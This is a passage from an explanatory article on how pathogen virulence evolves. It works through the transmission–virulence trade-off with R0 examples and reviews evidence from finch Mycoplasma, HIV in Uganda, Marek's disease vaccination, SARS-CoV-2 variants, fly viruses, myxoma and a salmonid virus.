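The brackets mean that β and ν vary with α. A strain that multiplies faster is more likely to infect the people its host meets, and the immune system may need longer to clear it, but it also does more harm. A mutation that makes the strain gentler therefore raises its fitness only if the host's longer survival outweighs the reduced transmission or quicker recovery. According to Cressler and colleagues, Anderson and May introduced this idea, called the trade-off hypothesis, to explain patterns in myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits, while Paul Ewald's *Host-Parasite Relations, Vectors, and the Evolution of Disease Severity* (1983) applied it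 to the severity of diseases that insects and other carriers transmit.

The link between virulence and recovery can keep a pathogen from evolving to be harmless, even if transmission never changes. Suppose that background deaths are negligible and that the recovery rate is 0.01/α per day, where α is virulence. At a virulence of 0.1, the recovery rate is also 0.1, and an infection lasts five days on average. With half that virulence, hosts recover at a rate of 0.2 per day, and the average infection lasts only four days. A strain with a virulence of 0.2 is harder to clear, but the extra deaths also cut the average to four days.

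### Three cases

Whether transmission favours an intermediate level of harm depends on how much each increase in virulence adds to a pathogen's spread. The table fixes μ + ν at 0.1 per day, so an infection that never kills lasts ten days. It compares strains with three levels of virulence under three assumptions about β, each scaled so that the strain with α = 0.1 infects one new host per day.

| Virulence α (per day) | Average length of infection | Share of infections that kill | R0 if β is constant | R0 if β is proportional to √α | R0 if β is proportional to α |
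|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 days | 20% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 days | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 days | 80% | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With constant β, every strain infects one host per day, and the strains differ only in how long their infections last. The least harmful strain lasts longest, so it infects the most hosts. A strain with no virulence would infect even more, with an R0 of 10, as the avirulence hypothesis predicts.

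If β is proportional to the square root of α, quadrupling the virulence only doubles the transmission rate. The strain with α = 0.4 infects two hosts a day but lasts two days, while the strain with α = 0.025 infects one host every two days and lasts eight. Both have an R0 of 4, which is 20% below that of the strain between them, with α = 0.1. That strain has the highest possible R0 because R0 is proportional to √α/(0.1 + α), which peaks when 0.1 + α = 2α, or α = 0.1.

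If β is proportional to α, R0 always rises with virulence. Doubling α doubles the transmission rate but less than doubles the rate at which infections end, because the 0.1 for recovery and background deaths stays the same. R0 therefore rises towards a ceiling of 10, with no intermediate optimum. Bull and Lauring (2014) point out in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* that a virus can enter cells and copy itself only so fast, so in practice this limit would stop the rise.

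An intermediate optimum therefore needs diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in harm adds less transmission than the last. Gomez and Plotkin (2026), in *Prevalence and the rate of antigenic evolution are jointly determined*, state this as a condition on the curve that relates β to α, which must flatten as it rises. The best virulence depends on how strongly the curve flattens. If β were proportional to α^0.9 instead of √α, the curve would still flatten, but the best virulence would be 0.9 per day, nine times as high. The peak can also be broad. In the square-root case, a strain with four times the best virulence still infects four hosts for every five infected by the best strain, so selection between them is weaker than the difference in harm might suggest.

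In the square-root case, the best virulence always equals μ + ν. If hosts begin to die faster of other causes, so that μ + ν rises to 0.2, the best virulence also rises to 0.2, because a pathogen loses less by killing a host that would soon have died anyway. Cressler and colleagues call this rise in virulence with host mortality one of the most widely accepted predictions of the theory, although it can fail when virulence also makes hosts easier for predators to catch.

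Quick recovery has a similar effect. Barril and Vegué (2026), in *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, modelled a population in which some hosts clear an infection within days and the rest never do. Low virulence evolved unless the hosts that never recover were rare. When they were rare, the pathogen adapted to the hosts that do recover, and the others died of it more often.

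Multiplying faster can reduce a pathogen's spread even when the host survives. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, describe two ways this can happen: a large pathogen population may provoke a stronger immune response, so that the host recovers sooner, or it may make the host feel ill enough to stay at home. Both can limit how fast a pathogen multiplies. Bull and Lauring stress that the theory's predictions depend on which trade-off the model assumes. If transmission trades off only against recovery, the model doesn't predict how deadly the disease will be.

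### Why the timing of an epidemic matters

The strain with the highest R0 wins in simple models because it leaves too few susceptible hosts for the others to persist. In the square-root case, the strain with an R0 of 5 spreads until only a fifth of the original susceptible hosts remain, at which point each infection causes exactly one more. A strain with an R0 of 4 would then cause only 0.8 new infections per infection, so it would die out. Barril and Vegué prove a general version of this result for any number of strains, assuming that no host ever carries two.

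Early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, how quickly a strain spreads matters more than the total number of infections each host causes. At the start, each host with the strain at α = 0.4 causes two new infections a day, and infections with this strain end at a rate of 0.5 a day, so its net growth rate is 1.5. For the strain at α = 0.1, the net rate is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. The more harmful strain therefore doubles relative to the other about once a day, despite its lower R0. It keeps growing faster until the susceptible hosts fall to 30% of their original number. At 20%, the strain at α = 0.1 holds steady and the more harmful one shrinks.

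Gomez and Plotkin give a general equation for this shift, which comes from work by Troy Day and Sylvain Gandon. It is a form of the Price equation, the formula Hendrycks used for AI:

dᾱ/dt = *S* Cov(α, β) − Var(α)

The left side is the rate at which average virulence changes, and *S* is the current number of susceptible hosts. Cov(α, β) measures how strongly virulence and transmission vary together across strains, and Var(α) measures how much the strains differ in virulence. Selection against virulence doesn't depend on the number of susceptible hosts, but selection for transmission does. So a pathogen can become more harmful during an outbreak and less harmful afterwards, even if the trade-off between virulence and transmission stays the same.

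The supply of hosts can also run out locally. If infected hosts meet only their neighbours, a highly transmissible strain soon surrounds itself with already infected hosts, while a slower strain still has susceptible ones nearby. Cressler and colleagues conclude that theory generally predicts lower virulence where hosts mix less.

### Competition inside one host

So far we have assumed that each host carries a single strain. When two strains share a host, the slower-growing one leaves more resources for its rival, and the host may die early anyway. Selection within the host then favours faster growth, while selection between hosts still favours keeping them alive. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) simulates this kind of conflict by alternating competition within groups with competition between groups to colonise new places. Average competitiveness first rose by about 20% in the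 within-group phase, then fell by about 40% in the between-group phase. These swings became smaller as the population approached its optimum.

*Beyond R0 Maximisation* (Lion and Metz, 2018) examines superinfection, in which a newly arrived strain takes over an infected host completely. Takeover is one more way for an infection to end. Suppose rivals take over hosts at a rate of 0.1 per day, whatever the virulence of the strain they replace. In the square-root case, the best virulence doubles to 0.2. A strain with that virulence has an R0 of only 4.7, so selection favours a strain that would spread less well in an uninfected population. If more virulent strains are also better at taking over, virulence rises further.

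Lion and Metz consider this normal and criticise textbooks for treating it as an exception. Selection maximises R0 only if a single number, such as how many susceptible hosts are left, captures the whole effect of other infections on a strain. With superinfection, the number of infected hosts also matters, and with incomplete immunity between strains, so does the number of recovered hosts. Strains with different levels of virulence can then coexist indefinitely, which is impossible if the strain with the highest R0 always wins.

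But competition doesn't always increase harm. If the strains in a host are close relatives, a strain that takes less from the host leaves more for others carrying the same genes, so lower virulence can evolve. Competition can also reduce harm when bacteria cooperate. Cressler and colleagues describe bacteria that release molecules to collect iron from the host, which neighbouring bacteria can use even if they make none. Strains that take the iron without contributing do well in mixed infections, and the infection as a whole does less harm.

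### Vectors, the environment and inheritance

Someone with a bad cold may stay in bed and infect nobody, whereas a mosquito can still bite a person too ill to move. Ewald therefore argued that diseases carried by vectors, such as mosquitoes, should evolve to be more harmful than diseases that spread only when hosts meet. Day (2002), in *The Evolution of Virulence in Vector-Borne and Directly Transmitted Parasites*, expressed this argument mathematically and found that it holds only under some assumptions.

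In Day's simplest model, a host's contacts fall immediately as the pathogen multiplies, and vector-borne pathogens evolve to be more harmful, as Ewald argued. In a more realistic version, contacts fall gradually as the illness goes on. Making the host ill still reduces a directly transmitted pathogen's spread, but the later days of an infection now offer fewer chances to spread, which favours multiplying quickly while the host is still active. If growth in pathogen numbers raises the death rate more steeply than it speeds up the loss of contacts, the directly transmitted pathogen evolves to be the more harmful one. Day suggests that vectors may also make disease more severe by delivering a larger starting dose.

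A similar argument applies to pathogens that can survive for a long time in water or soil. If they don't need a living host to carry them to the next one, they should lose less by killing their host. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* discusses this idea, also known as the Pharaoh's curse, and a rival hypothesis that predicts the opposite. The rival hypothesis is that a pathogen has limited resources, and what it uses for durability it can't use to exploit its host. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, found such a trade-off in a mosquito parasite.

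The models that Cressler and colleagues review partly support the Pharaoh's curse hypothesis, which predicts that longer survival outside the host favours virulence. For a pathogen that spreads only through the environment, longer survival raises infection rates for harmful and mild strains alike, so it favours virulence only while an epidemic is growing. The prediction holds if the pathogen also spreads directly, if it leaves the host only after death, or if several strains can infect one host.

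Transmission from parent to offspring favours milder strains, because the pathogen then depends on its host surviving and reproducing. Most pathogens that pass to offspring can also infect unrelated hosts. As infection becomes more common and few uninfected hosts remain, offspring become the main source of new hosts, and selection shifts towards milder strains.

### Harm that brings the pathogen no benefit

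A harmful trait may not help the pathogen spread. The bacterium that causes botulism lives in soil, and its toxin can kill people who eat badly canned food. Levin thinks the toxin is hard to explain as an adaptation for killing people, since they don't help keep the bacterium in circulation. He calls this coincidental evolution, in which a trait has, or once had, some other function and harms people as a side effect. His milder example is *E. coli*, which may have evolved its sticky surface molecules to colonise the gut. In the urinary tract, the same molecules cause painful inflammation, which may help to clear the bacteria.

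Levin's other explanation is short-sighted evolution. Some bacteria that cause meningitis normally live in the nose and throat and spread in droplets. A variant that can invade the fluid around the brain faces few competitors there and multiplies. Selection favours it within that patient, even though it can't spread from there to another host. Poliovirus may be similar, since it spreads from the mouth and gut but does its worst damage in the nervous system. Neither disease needs a trade-off to persist, because the invasion can start again in each new host.

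Even in infections that spread from the patient, part of the harm may be useless to the pathogen. *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* separates the damage a parasite does by using its host's resources to grow from damage that doesn't depend on its growth, such as the effects of a toxin. Some of the damage can also come from the host's own immune response. A mutation that removed the useless harm without reducing transmission would lengthen the infection, as in the case with constant β. Severe harm is therefore weak evidence that harm benefits the pathogen. Levin proposes a more direct test. If harm helps transmission, the harmful variants should be common at the place from which the infection spreads.

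### What the trade-off assumes

The trade-off applies only if harm and spread share a cause, harm shortens the time available for spreading, and variants reliably pass on their traits.

If transmission and virulence share a cause, a change in one forces a change in the other. Levin criticises Ewald for assuming this link and then predicting that more opportunities for transmission will always produce more virulence, in diseases as different as cholera and AIDS. Even where the link exists, it may not yet limit a particular strain. Bull and Lauring draw the constraint as a boundary on the combinations of transmission and mortality that a pathogen can reach. A strain well inside the boundary can become more transmissible without becoming more deadly, but once it reaches the boundary, further gains in transmission require higher mortality. An intermediate optimum for virulence also requires transmission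 to rise by less and less as virulence increases, as the case with β proportional to α shows.

Harm to a host shortens the time a pathogen has to spread only if the host is still infectious and its survival matters for transmission. Kun and colleagues give Ebola as an exception, because people can catch it from corpses. In other diseases, the worst damage comes after the infectious period has ended, when it no longer affects transmission. The lost time can also be too small to matter. If a disease kills one infected person in a thousand, preventing all those deaths would lengthen the average infection by about 0.1%, so some other disadvantage must be limiting how fast the pathogen multiplies. If people stop harm from shortening infections, for example with a vaccine that keeps infected hosts alive but doesn't stop them from infecting others, theory predicts that virulence will rise.

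Breeding true means that a harmful strain causes harmful infections in the next host too. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* lists heritable virulence and diminishing returns as separate requirements. If differences in severity come mostly from the hosts, selection has little variation among pathogens to act on. Frequent mutation can also cancel a strain's advantage, as unreliable copying did for the variant with a 10% edge.

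## What pathogen data show about harm and spread

The trade-off hypothesis predicts four measurable relationships: strains that multiply faster should do more harm and transmit faster, and more harmful strains should transmit faster and be harder to clear. For *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) screened 6,122 studies for evidence on these relationships. Only 29 had usable data on even one.

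Acevedo and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from each study instead of pooling the published conclusions. They put all the measurements on a common scale and fitted the same curve to each dataset:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

Here x might be how fast a strain multiplies and y how much harm it does. A positive b₁ means y rises with x, and a negative b₂ means the rise levels off. Both x and y are measured in standard deviations, so if the relationship is a straight line and b₁ is 0.64, a strain one standard deviation above average in x is 0.64 standard deviations above average in y. The table gives the average estimates, with standard errors, from the broader of two analyses, which included vector-borne diseases and indirect measures of harm such as weight loss.

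| Relationship | Studies | Slope (b₁) | Curvature (b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication and virulence | 14 | 0.64 ± 0.17 | −0.03 ± 0.15 |
| Replication and transmission | 10 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
| Virulence and transmission | 9 | −0.02 ± 0.29 | −0.06 ± 0.21 |
| Virulence and recovery | 1 | too few data | too few data |

Faster replication clearly goes with more harm and more transmission. An intermediate optimum requires diminishing returns, but none of the curvature estimates differs reliably from zero, so the data don't show whether returns diminish. Removing one study changes the curvature estimate in the second row from 0.14 to −0.16.

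The slope for virulence and transmission is almost flat, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.55, so the nine studies are compatible with a substantial positive or negative link. None of the nine met the stricter criteria, which required direct transmission and measurements that match the theory. The two well-supported relationships don't together establish that harm must rise with transmission. With one exception, they come from different studies, mostly of different parasites, so nobody knows whether both hold in the same disease.

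Many experiments also test only two or three strains, many times each, and that is too few strains to reveal a curve. Acevedo and colleagues recommend testing more strains with fewer repeats.

### Comparisons between species

In *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017) found that slower-growing pathogens were deadlier, the opposite of what one might expect if fast replication does harm. They compared the laboratory growth rates of 61 human pathogens, 50 of them bacteria, with the share of untreated patients each kills, and accounted for similarities between related species. Pathogens that people inhale, or that enter through wounds, were deadlier than those that people swallow. Deadliness did not depend on whether symptoms such as coughing or diarrhoea help the disease spread.

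Leggett and colleagues suggest that slow-growing pathogens often survive by attacking or disabling immune cells, which may do more damage than outgrowing them. Their data only partly support this explanation. Species that subvert the immune system needed fewer cells to start an infection, but they weren't significantly deadlier.

The choice of measures may also affect the result. Growth in a laboratory culture only roughly predicts growth in a patient. The comparison used the share of patients who die instead of the death rate α used in the theory, so slow-growing species that take years to kill could look more virulent than they would by that rate.

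Leggett and colleagues don't think their result refutes the trade-off hypothesis, which concerns strains that differ in how heavily they exploit the host but are otherwise alike. Species differ in many more ways. The anthrax bacterium kills 90–100% of the people it infects, often within 48 hours, while its close relative *Bacillus cereus* usually causes a day or two of nausea and diarrhoea. Turner, Kamath and colleagues (2021) report in *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* that *B. cereus* has repeatedly gained the ability to cause an anthrax-like disease by acquiring plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Acquiring plasmids changes a pathogen abruptly rather than moving it gradually along a trade-off curve.

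Turner and colleagues focused on parasites that wait for their next host in a reservoir such as soil or water. They listed 22 studies of how such parasites perform both inside and outside the host. Six were purely theoretical. Of the 16 with data, nine reported a trade-off between the two, five found no relationship and two found that the result depended on conditions. Turner and colleagues conclude that there is no common pattern, even among parasites that spread in the same way. They also found that a quarter of the studies they considered for the list had used the number of infectious particles to measure both harm and transmission, which produces a relationship whatever the parasite is like.

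Comparisons between species conflict here as well. Among human respiratory pathogens, those that last longer outside the body kill a larger share of patients. Among viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, those that multiply fastest survive least well outside it, because they have thinner shells and pack their genomes differently. The mosquito parasite that Silva and Koella studied showed a similar trade-off. Spores from lines selected for late transmission survived less well outside the host. Temperature didn't change this, which suggests the weakness lay in the spores themselves.

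### A finch disease with an intermediate optimum

In 1994, the poultry bacterium *Mycoplasma gallisepticum* began spreading among house finches in the eastern United States. It inflames the eyes, and blinded finches starve or are killed by predators. Biologists think it killed millions of finches within a few years.

For *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* (2020), Bonneaud, Tardy and colleagues infected wild finches from Arizona, where the disease has never occurred, with 55 samples of the bacterium collected over 20 years. They gave most samples to one bird each and housed every infected bird with a healthy cage-mate. Regular swabs showed when the cage-mate caught the infection. The researchers could therefore measure both harm and spread in the same variants, and they had enough variants to reveal a curve.

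The researchers treated an infection as lethal once the bird stopped trying to avoid a human hand, since such a bird would soon die in the wild. A sample's fitness was the number of days before that point multiplied by its transmission rate. The transmission rate was one divided by the number of days the sample took to reach the cage-mate. A sample that left its host active for 20 days and reached the cage-mate after five would have a fitness of 20 × 1/5, or 4.

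Among the 46 samples in the final analysis, those that caused worse swelling spread faster but also disabled their hosts sooner. Samples that caused intermediate swelling had the highest fitness, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. But neither the number of bacteria in a bird nor how fast they multiplied explained how fast a sample spread. The disease travels in discharge from the eyes, so the inflammation itself probably helps it spread. If so, harm and transmission can be linked without replication causing both, and measuring only replication would have missed the trade-off.

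The experiment used only one bird for nearly every sample. No bird recovered, so the experiment couldn't show whether virulence affected recovery. It also ended after 35 days, so the researchers had to assume how long non-lethal infections would have lasted. The intermediate optimum appeared whether they assumed 35 days or 83. Because each infected finch had a single cage-mate, the experiment also couldn't measure how many birds a sick finch would infect in a flock.

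Despite the intermediate optimum, the disease has become steadily more harmful. In *Contrasting evolution of virulence and replication rate in an emerging bacterial pathogen*, Tardy, Giraudeau and colleagues (2019) also infected previously unexposed finches with 55 samples from the epidemic. By the same criterion, all the birds given samples from 1994–1996 would have survived in the wild, compared with 25% of those given samples from 2007 and 10% of those given samples from 2015. Replication rose at first and then stopped rising, while harm continued to increase.

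Finches in the affected areas evolved resistance within about 12 years, which in theory should favour more harmful strains. Tardy and colleagues used birds without resistance so that they could isolate changes in the bacterium. Eastern finches may therefore be no sicker than they were in the 1990s, even though the bacterium has become far more dangerous to birds that have never encountered it.

### HIV and a moving estimate of the optimum

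HIV offers a similar opportunity in people. After an early peak, the amount of virus in an untreated person's blood settles at a fairly steady level, called the set-point viral load. This level varies more than ten-thousandfold between people. A higher level makes transmission more likely and brings on AIDS sooner.

Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues (2016), in *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, estimated how viral load affects both transmission and progression to AIDS, using a long-running study in the Rakai district. They followed 817 couples in which only one partner had HIV at first. The transmission rate rose from 0.019 per year at the lowest viral loads to 0.14 at the highest. Among 562 people with a known approximate date of infection, the expected time to AIDS fell from 40 years at the lowest viral loads to 5 at the highest.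 Multiplying the rate by the time gives almost the same number of transmissions at both extremes, 0.76 at the lowest and 0.70 at the highest. In the researchers' model, the average viral load best for the virus's spread was between these extremes, at about 2,500 copies per millilitre of blood (confidence interval 400 to 10,000).

Viral loads in Rakai were well above this, so the model predicted a decline. The typical load did fall, from about 30,000 copies in people infected in 1995–1999 to about 9,000 in those infected from 2010 onwards, although the second group contained only 27 people. The speed of the predicted decline also depended on how the virus changes inside each person, and the researchers had little data on that.

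In Europe and North America, by contrast, viral loads rose two- to fourfold over 28 years, according to estimates that Blanquart and colleagues cite. Kun and colleagues list studies that found HIV becoming more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, and one that found no change in Switzerland. These trends don't necessarily contradict the trade-off hypothesis, because a virus below its optimal virulence should become more harmful.

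Estimates of the optimal viral load differ widely. *An HIV Epidemic Model Based on Viral Load Dynamics* cites an earlier estimate of about 33,000 copies, close to the median of 28,000 across 57 studies, and its own simulated epidemics settled at about 56,000. The 33,000 figure is thirteen times the estimate from Rakai. If it had applied in Uganda, viral loads there would already have been near the optimum in the late 1990s, and the same theory would have predicted almost no change.

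HIV viral load is at least partly heritable. *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability*, which covered 2,028 people in five European countries, attributed 31% of the variation in set-point viral load to the virus's genes (confidence interval 15% to 43%). That is surprisingly high for a virus that evolves so quickly inside each person. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* proposes that viral load depends on many mutations that each slow the virus slightly. In its simulations, selection removed these mutations so gradually that viral load changed little during an infection, and the next person received a virus much like the original.

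### When a vaccine removes the cost of killing

Marek's disease is a viral disease that causes tumours and paralysis in chickens, which catch it by inhaling dust from the feathers of infected birds. The vaccines that farmers have used since 1970 protect chickens from illness, but vaccinated birds can still catch and shed the virus. Theory predicts that virulence will rise under these conditions.

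*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested this with five strains. In unvaccinated chickens, the mildest strain killed 60% of birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed every bird within ten days, before it had shed much virus. Most vaccinated birds survived and shed virus for weeks, though less on any given day. Over the whole experiment, vaccination reduced the total amount of virus each bird shed for the mildest strain but increased it by several orders of magnitude for the deadliest.

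In a second experiment, infected chickens lived with healthy, unvaccinated ones. When the infected birds were also unvaccinated, the two deadliest strains infected none of their companions. When the infected birds were vaccinated, both strains infected and killed every companion. A third strain was slightly less lethal, taking six days longer to kill all its unvaccinated hosts. In that time it shed about a hundred times as much virus as the deadliest two, which was enough to infect every companion even when the infected birds were unvaccinated.

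These experiments are good evidence that early death can limit a pathogen's spread and that keeping hosts alive can remove that limit, but they don't establish that vaccination made Marek's disease worse. A more aggressive form of the disease had appeared by the 1950s, well before the first vaccine. Read and colleagues note that the lifespan of meat chickens has halved as farming has intensified, which would also favour strains that act quickly. *Livestock disease resilience*, a review of disease in farm animals, considers the vaccine explanation plausible but finds no direct evidence for it from transmission studies.

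Leaky vaccines can also protect unvaccinated birds. In an experiment described in the same review, unvaccinated chickens were less likely to fall ill, and shed less virus, if they caught the infection from vaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* gives a possible reason: vaccinated birds often carry less of the pathogen, so they may expose their companions to a smaller dose. The two results are compatible if the effect of vaccination depends on the strain. Vaccination lets a strain spread that would otherwise kill its hosts too fast to do so, but for a strain that spreads without vaccination, the smaller dose may matter more.

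It's unclear how many other diseases resemble Marek's. Bull and Antia (2022) point out in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the original theory assumed a particular trade-off among transmission, mortality and recovery, and that things other than death can limit transmission. If a disease spreads less because sick people stay at home, for example, a vaccine that prevents deaths may do little to favour deadlier strains. Read and colleagues note that most human vaccines block transmission, aren't in widespread use or are too new to have had much effect on evolution.

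### Do viruses become milder?

Boudry repeats a popular belief that viruses often become less lethal. *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump* traces the belief's acceptance to the myxoma virus, which became less virulent in Australian rabbits. But Barril and Vegué report that experiments have never confirmed a universal trend towards harmlessness.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is the case most people now have in mind. Kun and colleagues went through its main variants in order:

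| Variant | Spread | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Original virus | R0 of 2–2.5 in early estimates | About 0.7% of cases |
| D614G | About 30% more transmissible than the original | Unchanged |
| Alpha | 50–100% more transmissible | About 50% higher than for D614G |
| Delta | R0 of about 5 | Perhaps as high as for Alpha |
| Omicron | R0 of about 8 | Lower |

Each variant spread more easily than the one before, but the risk of death stayed the same or rose until Omicron. The Beta and Gamma variants were also more transmissible and deadlier than the original. Comparing only the first year of the pandemic with the years after Omicron shows the virus becoming milder but misses the rise in deadliness between them.

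There is also little reason to think the trade-off made the virus milder. Deaths usually occur one to two weeks after symptoms begin, when a patient may have stopped shedding live virus, and most transmission happens before the disease becomes severe. A variant that kills fewer patients therefore gains little extra time to spread. It is unclear whether more virus in the body means a higher risk of death, since studies have found positive, negative and no correlation. Kun and colleagues add that immunity wanes and new variants partly evade it, which can favour higher virulence.

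Death rates can also fall when the virus hasn't changed. *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* distinguishes two ways in which a host affects virulence: resistance, the ability to clear a parasite, and tolerance, the ability to limit its damage. Earlier infections, vaccines and antiviral drugs can all reduce the harm a virus does. Suppose a virus kills 1% of infected people who have no immunity, and immunity cuts that risk by 90%. Once 80% of the people it infects are immune, it kills 0.28% of them. The virus looks less than a third as lethal, though it hasn't changed. Tardy and colleagues avoided this problem by using finches that had never been exposed to the disease. Few human populations were still unexposed by the time Omicron spread, so raw death rates couldn't show whether the virus was milder or people were better protected.

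The record of other pathogens is mixed. HIV seems to have become milder in Uganda and more harmful in several richer countries. Marek's disease and the finch bacterium both became deadlier. According to Kun and colleagues, smallpox also grew more virulent over the centuries, as the virus lost genes that had helped it evade the immune system but had also limited the damage it did. These cases can neither support nor refute the claim that viruses often become milder, because nobody has drawn a random sample of viruses and followed their lethality in comparable hosts. Viruses that attract attention because they are exceptionally lethal also have more room to become milder than deadlier, so declines are easier to find among famous epidemics. Kun and colleagues don't predict whether SARS-CoV-2 will become more or less lethal.

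### Which predictions succeed

The theory does better when it predicts how a change in conditions will alter one pathogen, or a group of very similar ones. Cressler and colleagues found the strongest support for the prediction that transmission from parent to offspring favours milder parasites. Among nematode worms that live on fig wasps and have similar ways of life, the species with more opportunity to infect unrelated hosts did more damage. In several experiments, researchers changed the balance between the two routes and found that harm fell when parasites depended more on infecting their hosts' offspring and rose when they could more easily reach unrelated hosts. In another experiment, virulent parasites dominated where hosts mixed freely, while milder ones that passed to offspring dominated where hosts mixed less.

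Other predictions have less support. Cressler and colleagues call the evidence that vectors favour more harmful diseases equivocal. Some human diseases fit the pattern, but plant diseases carried by insects show little sign of the underlying trade-off. They knew of no experiment that had tested the prediction about survival outside the host by directly changing how a parasite spreads. They also complain that experiments seldom measure the death, transmission and recovery rates used in the models, so a prediction may fail as easily because of poor measurement as because the theory is wrong.

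It is hard to predict how harmful a particular pathogen will become. For HIV, researchers have estimated transmission, the length of infection and heritability, but the estimated optimum still differs thirteenfold between studies. For most pathogens, they don't have these estimates.

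## What happens to harm when a pathogen enters a new host

Virulence is even harder to predict when a pathogen has just entered a new species. If selection has balanced harm against spread, it did so in the old host, and the same pathogen may behave very differently in the new one. Ebola virus seems to cause almost no symptoms in bats but often kills people and other primates. Longdon, Hadfield and colleagues argue in *The Causes and Consequences of Changes in Virulence following Pathogen Host Shifts* (2015) that such harm is probably bad for the pathogen too, because hosts that die too quickly have less chance to pass it on. Selection has not yet adjusted the pathogen's virulence to the new host, and the new host hasn't evolved ways to limit the damage.

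When a pathogen becomes more virulent after entering a new host, the cause may be selection in another species. Selection favoured a variant of West Nile virus that is especially deadly to American crows, but Visher and colleagues note that it may have done so in another bird species or in the insects that carry the virus.

Many infections of new species spread little or not at all. Longdon, Brockhurst and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution and Genetics of Virus Host Shifts*, call an infection a spillover if the new host infects no others, or starts only a short chain of infections that dies out. A host jump requires sustained transmission. Bird flu in people is usually a spillover, and it typically causes severe disease with little or no onward transmission. It tends to infect the lower airways, which flu viruses have difficulty entering and leaving. In this case, the severity of the disease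 does not help the virus spread.

### One virus in 48 species of fly

Longdon and colleagues infected 48 species of fruit fly with the same strain of a virus to find out how far the harm depends on the host. The strain came from *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly, to which it is moderately harmful. Because every species received the same strain, differences in harm between species could not come from the virus evolving in its new hosts.

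In some species, infected flies died no faster than uninfected ones over 20 days, while in two others about 90% were dead by the fourth day. The flies' family tree accounted for 75% of the variation between species (confidence interval 48% to 97%), with close relatives suffering similar harm. But the virus was neither consistently deadlier nor consistently milder in species more distantly related to its original host, *D. melanogaster*.

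Evolutionary distance does seem to matter for human diseases. Visher and colleagues cite analyses in which viruses from other primates tended to kill fewer people and spread better between them, while viruses from more distant relatives, especially bats, tended to kill more people and spread poorly. The fly result may differ because of the range of hosts involved, since the flies shared an ancestor about 40 million years ago. Some of the flies may also not have been new hosts, because nobody has systematically surveyed which species their virus infects in the wild.

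Flies died faster in species where the virus multiplied more, as the trade-off hypothesis assumes. Killing the host usually limits a pathogen's spread, but it may not here. The virus spread in 11% of trials when healthy flies lived with an infected one, and in 80% when young flies grew up alongside the corpse of an infected fly. If corpses are also the main source of infection in nature, selection would favour multiplying as fast as possible, regardless of the harm to the host.

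### The rabbit virus that became milder

The textbook case of virulence after a host jump is myxoma virus, which is fairly harmless in the South American rabbits it came from. In the mid-twentieth century, Australia released it to control European rabbits, and at first it killed as many as 99.8% of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over, because rabbits infected with them survived longer and kept spreading the virus. Researchers confirmed the change by testing different strains in comparable rabbits, and found that strains of intermediate virulence spread best.

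The virus never became harmless, and Visher and colleagues cite evidence that its virulence began to rise again once the rabbits evolved resistance. *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump* points out that the starting point was also unusual, because the people who released the virus deliberately chose an extremely virulent strain. That makes the case poor evidence about jumps that begin with a mild infection.

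### The salmon virus that became deadlier

The same paper, published in December 2025, describes a virus that changed in the opposite direction. Infectious hematopoietic necrosis virus has infected sockeye salmon in the Pacific Northwest for well over a century. In the late 1960s it jumped to rainbow trout on fish farms and formed a separate lineage. The researchers tested 16 archived samples collected between 1974 and 2017, 11 from the trout lineage and five from the salmon lineage. They used fish with no known resistance to avoid the effect of rising immunity, which complicates the record of COVID-19.

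In trout, the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) rose by about 2.3% for each year later that a trout-lineage sample was collected. Over 43 years, that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the 1974 virus killed half the fish, the 2017 virus would kill about 73%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 5.1% a year, so the odds may not have risen at all or may have risen more than eightfold.

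Another reason for caution is that only two of the 11 trout-lineage samples came from the 1970s, while four came from 1990–1991 and five from 2014–2017. One of the two early samples, from 1976, was the least deadly of all 11 at the temperature farms normally use. It came from British Columbia, whereas the other ten came from a single valley in Idaho, so some of the apparent rise over time could be a difference between places.

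Evidence from elsewhere makes a real increase more plausible. The virus jumped from salmon to trout separately in Japan, and later samples there were also more virulent. Researchers in Italy found that virulence rose rapidly in a European branch of the trout lineage. In earlier work on North American trout, the more virulent samples multiplied more and infected fish shed them for longer. This could help the virus spread, but nobody has directly measured whether these samples infect more fish. Fish farming may have contributed, since farms keep genetically similar fish at high density and make them grow quickly. The researchers did not test any of these explanations. They found no trend in virulence over time when they tested the salmon lineage in salmon, but they had only five samples.

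The difference between the two lineages is much clearer than the trend within one of them. The study estimated these ranges for the probability of death:

| Virus lineage | In sockeye salmon | In rainbow trout |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 18–70% | 1–36% |
| Trout | 1–5% | 17–87% |

The oldest trout-lineage samples already showed this pattern. Within about a decade of the jump, the virus had become much more harmful to trout and nearly harmless to salmon. Virulence then rose more slowly, so a study that began with the 1974 samples would miss the largest change.

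### Mild jumps and missing evidence

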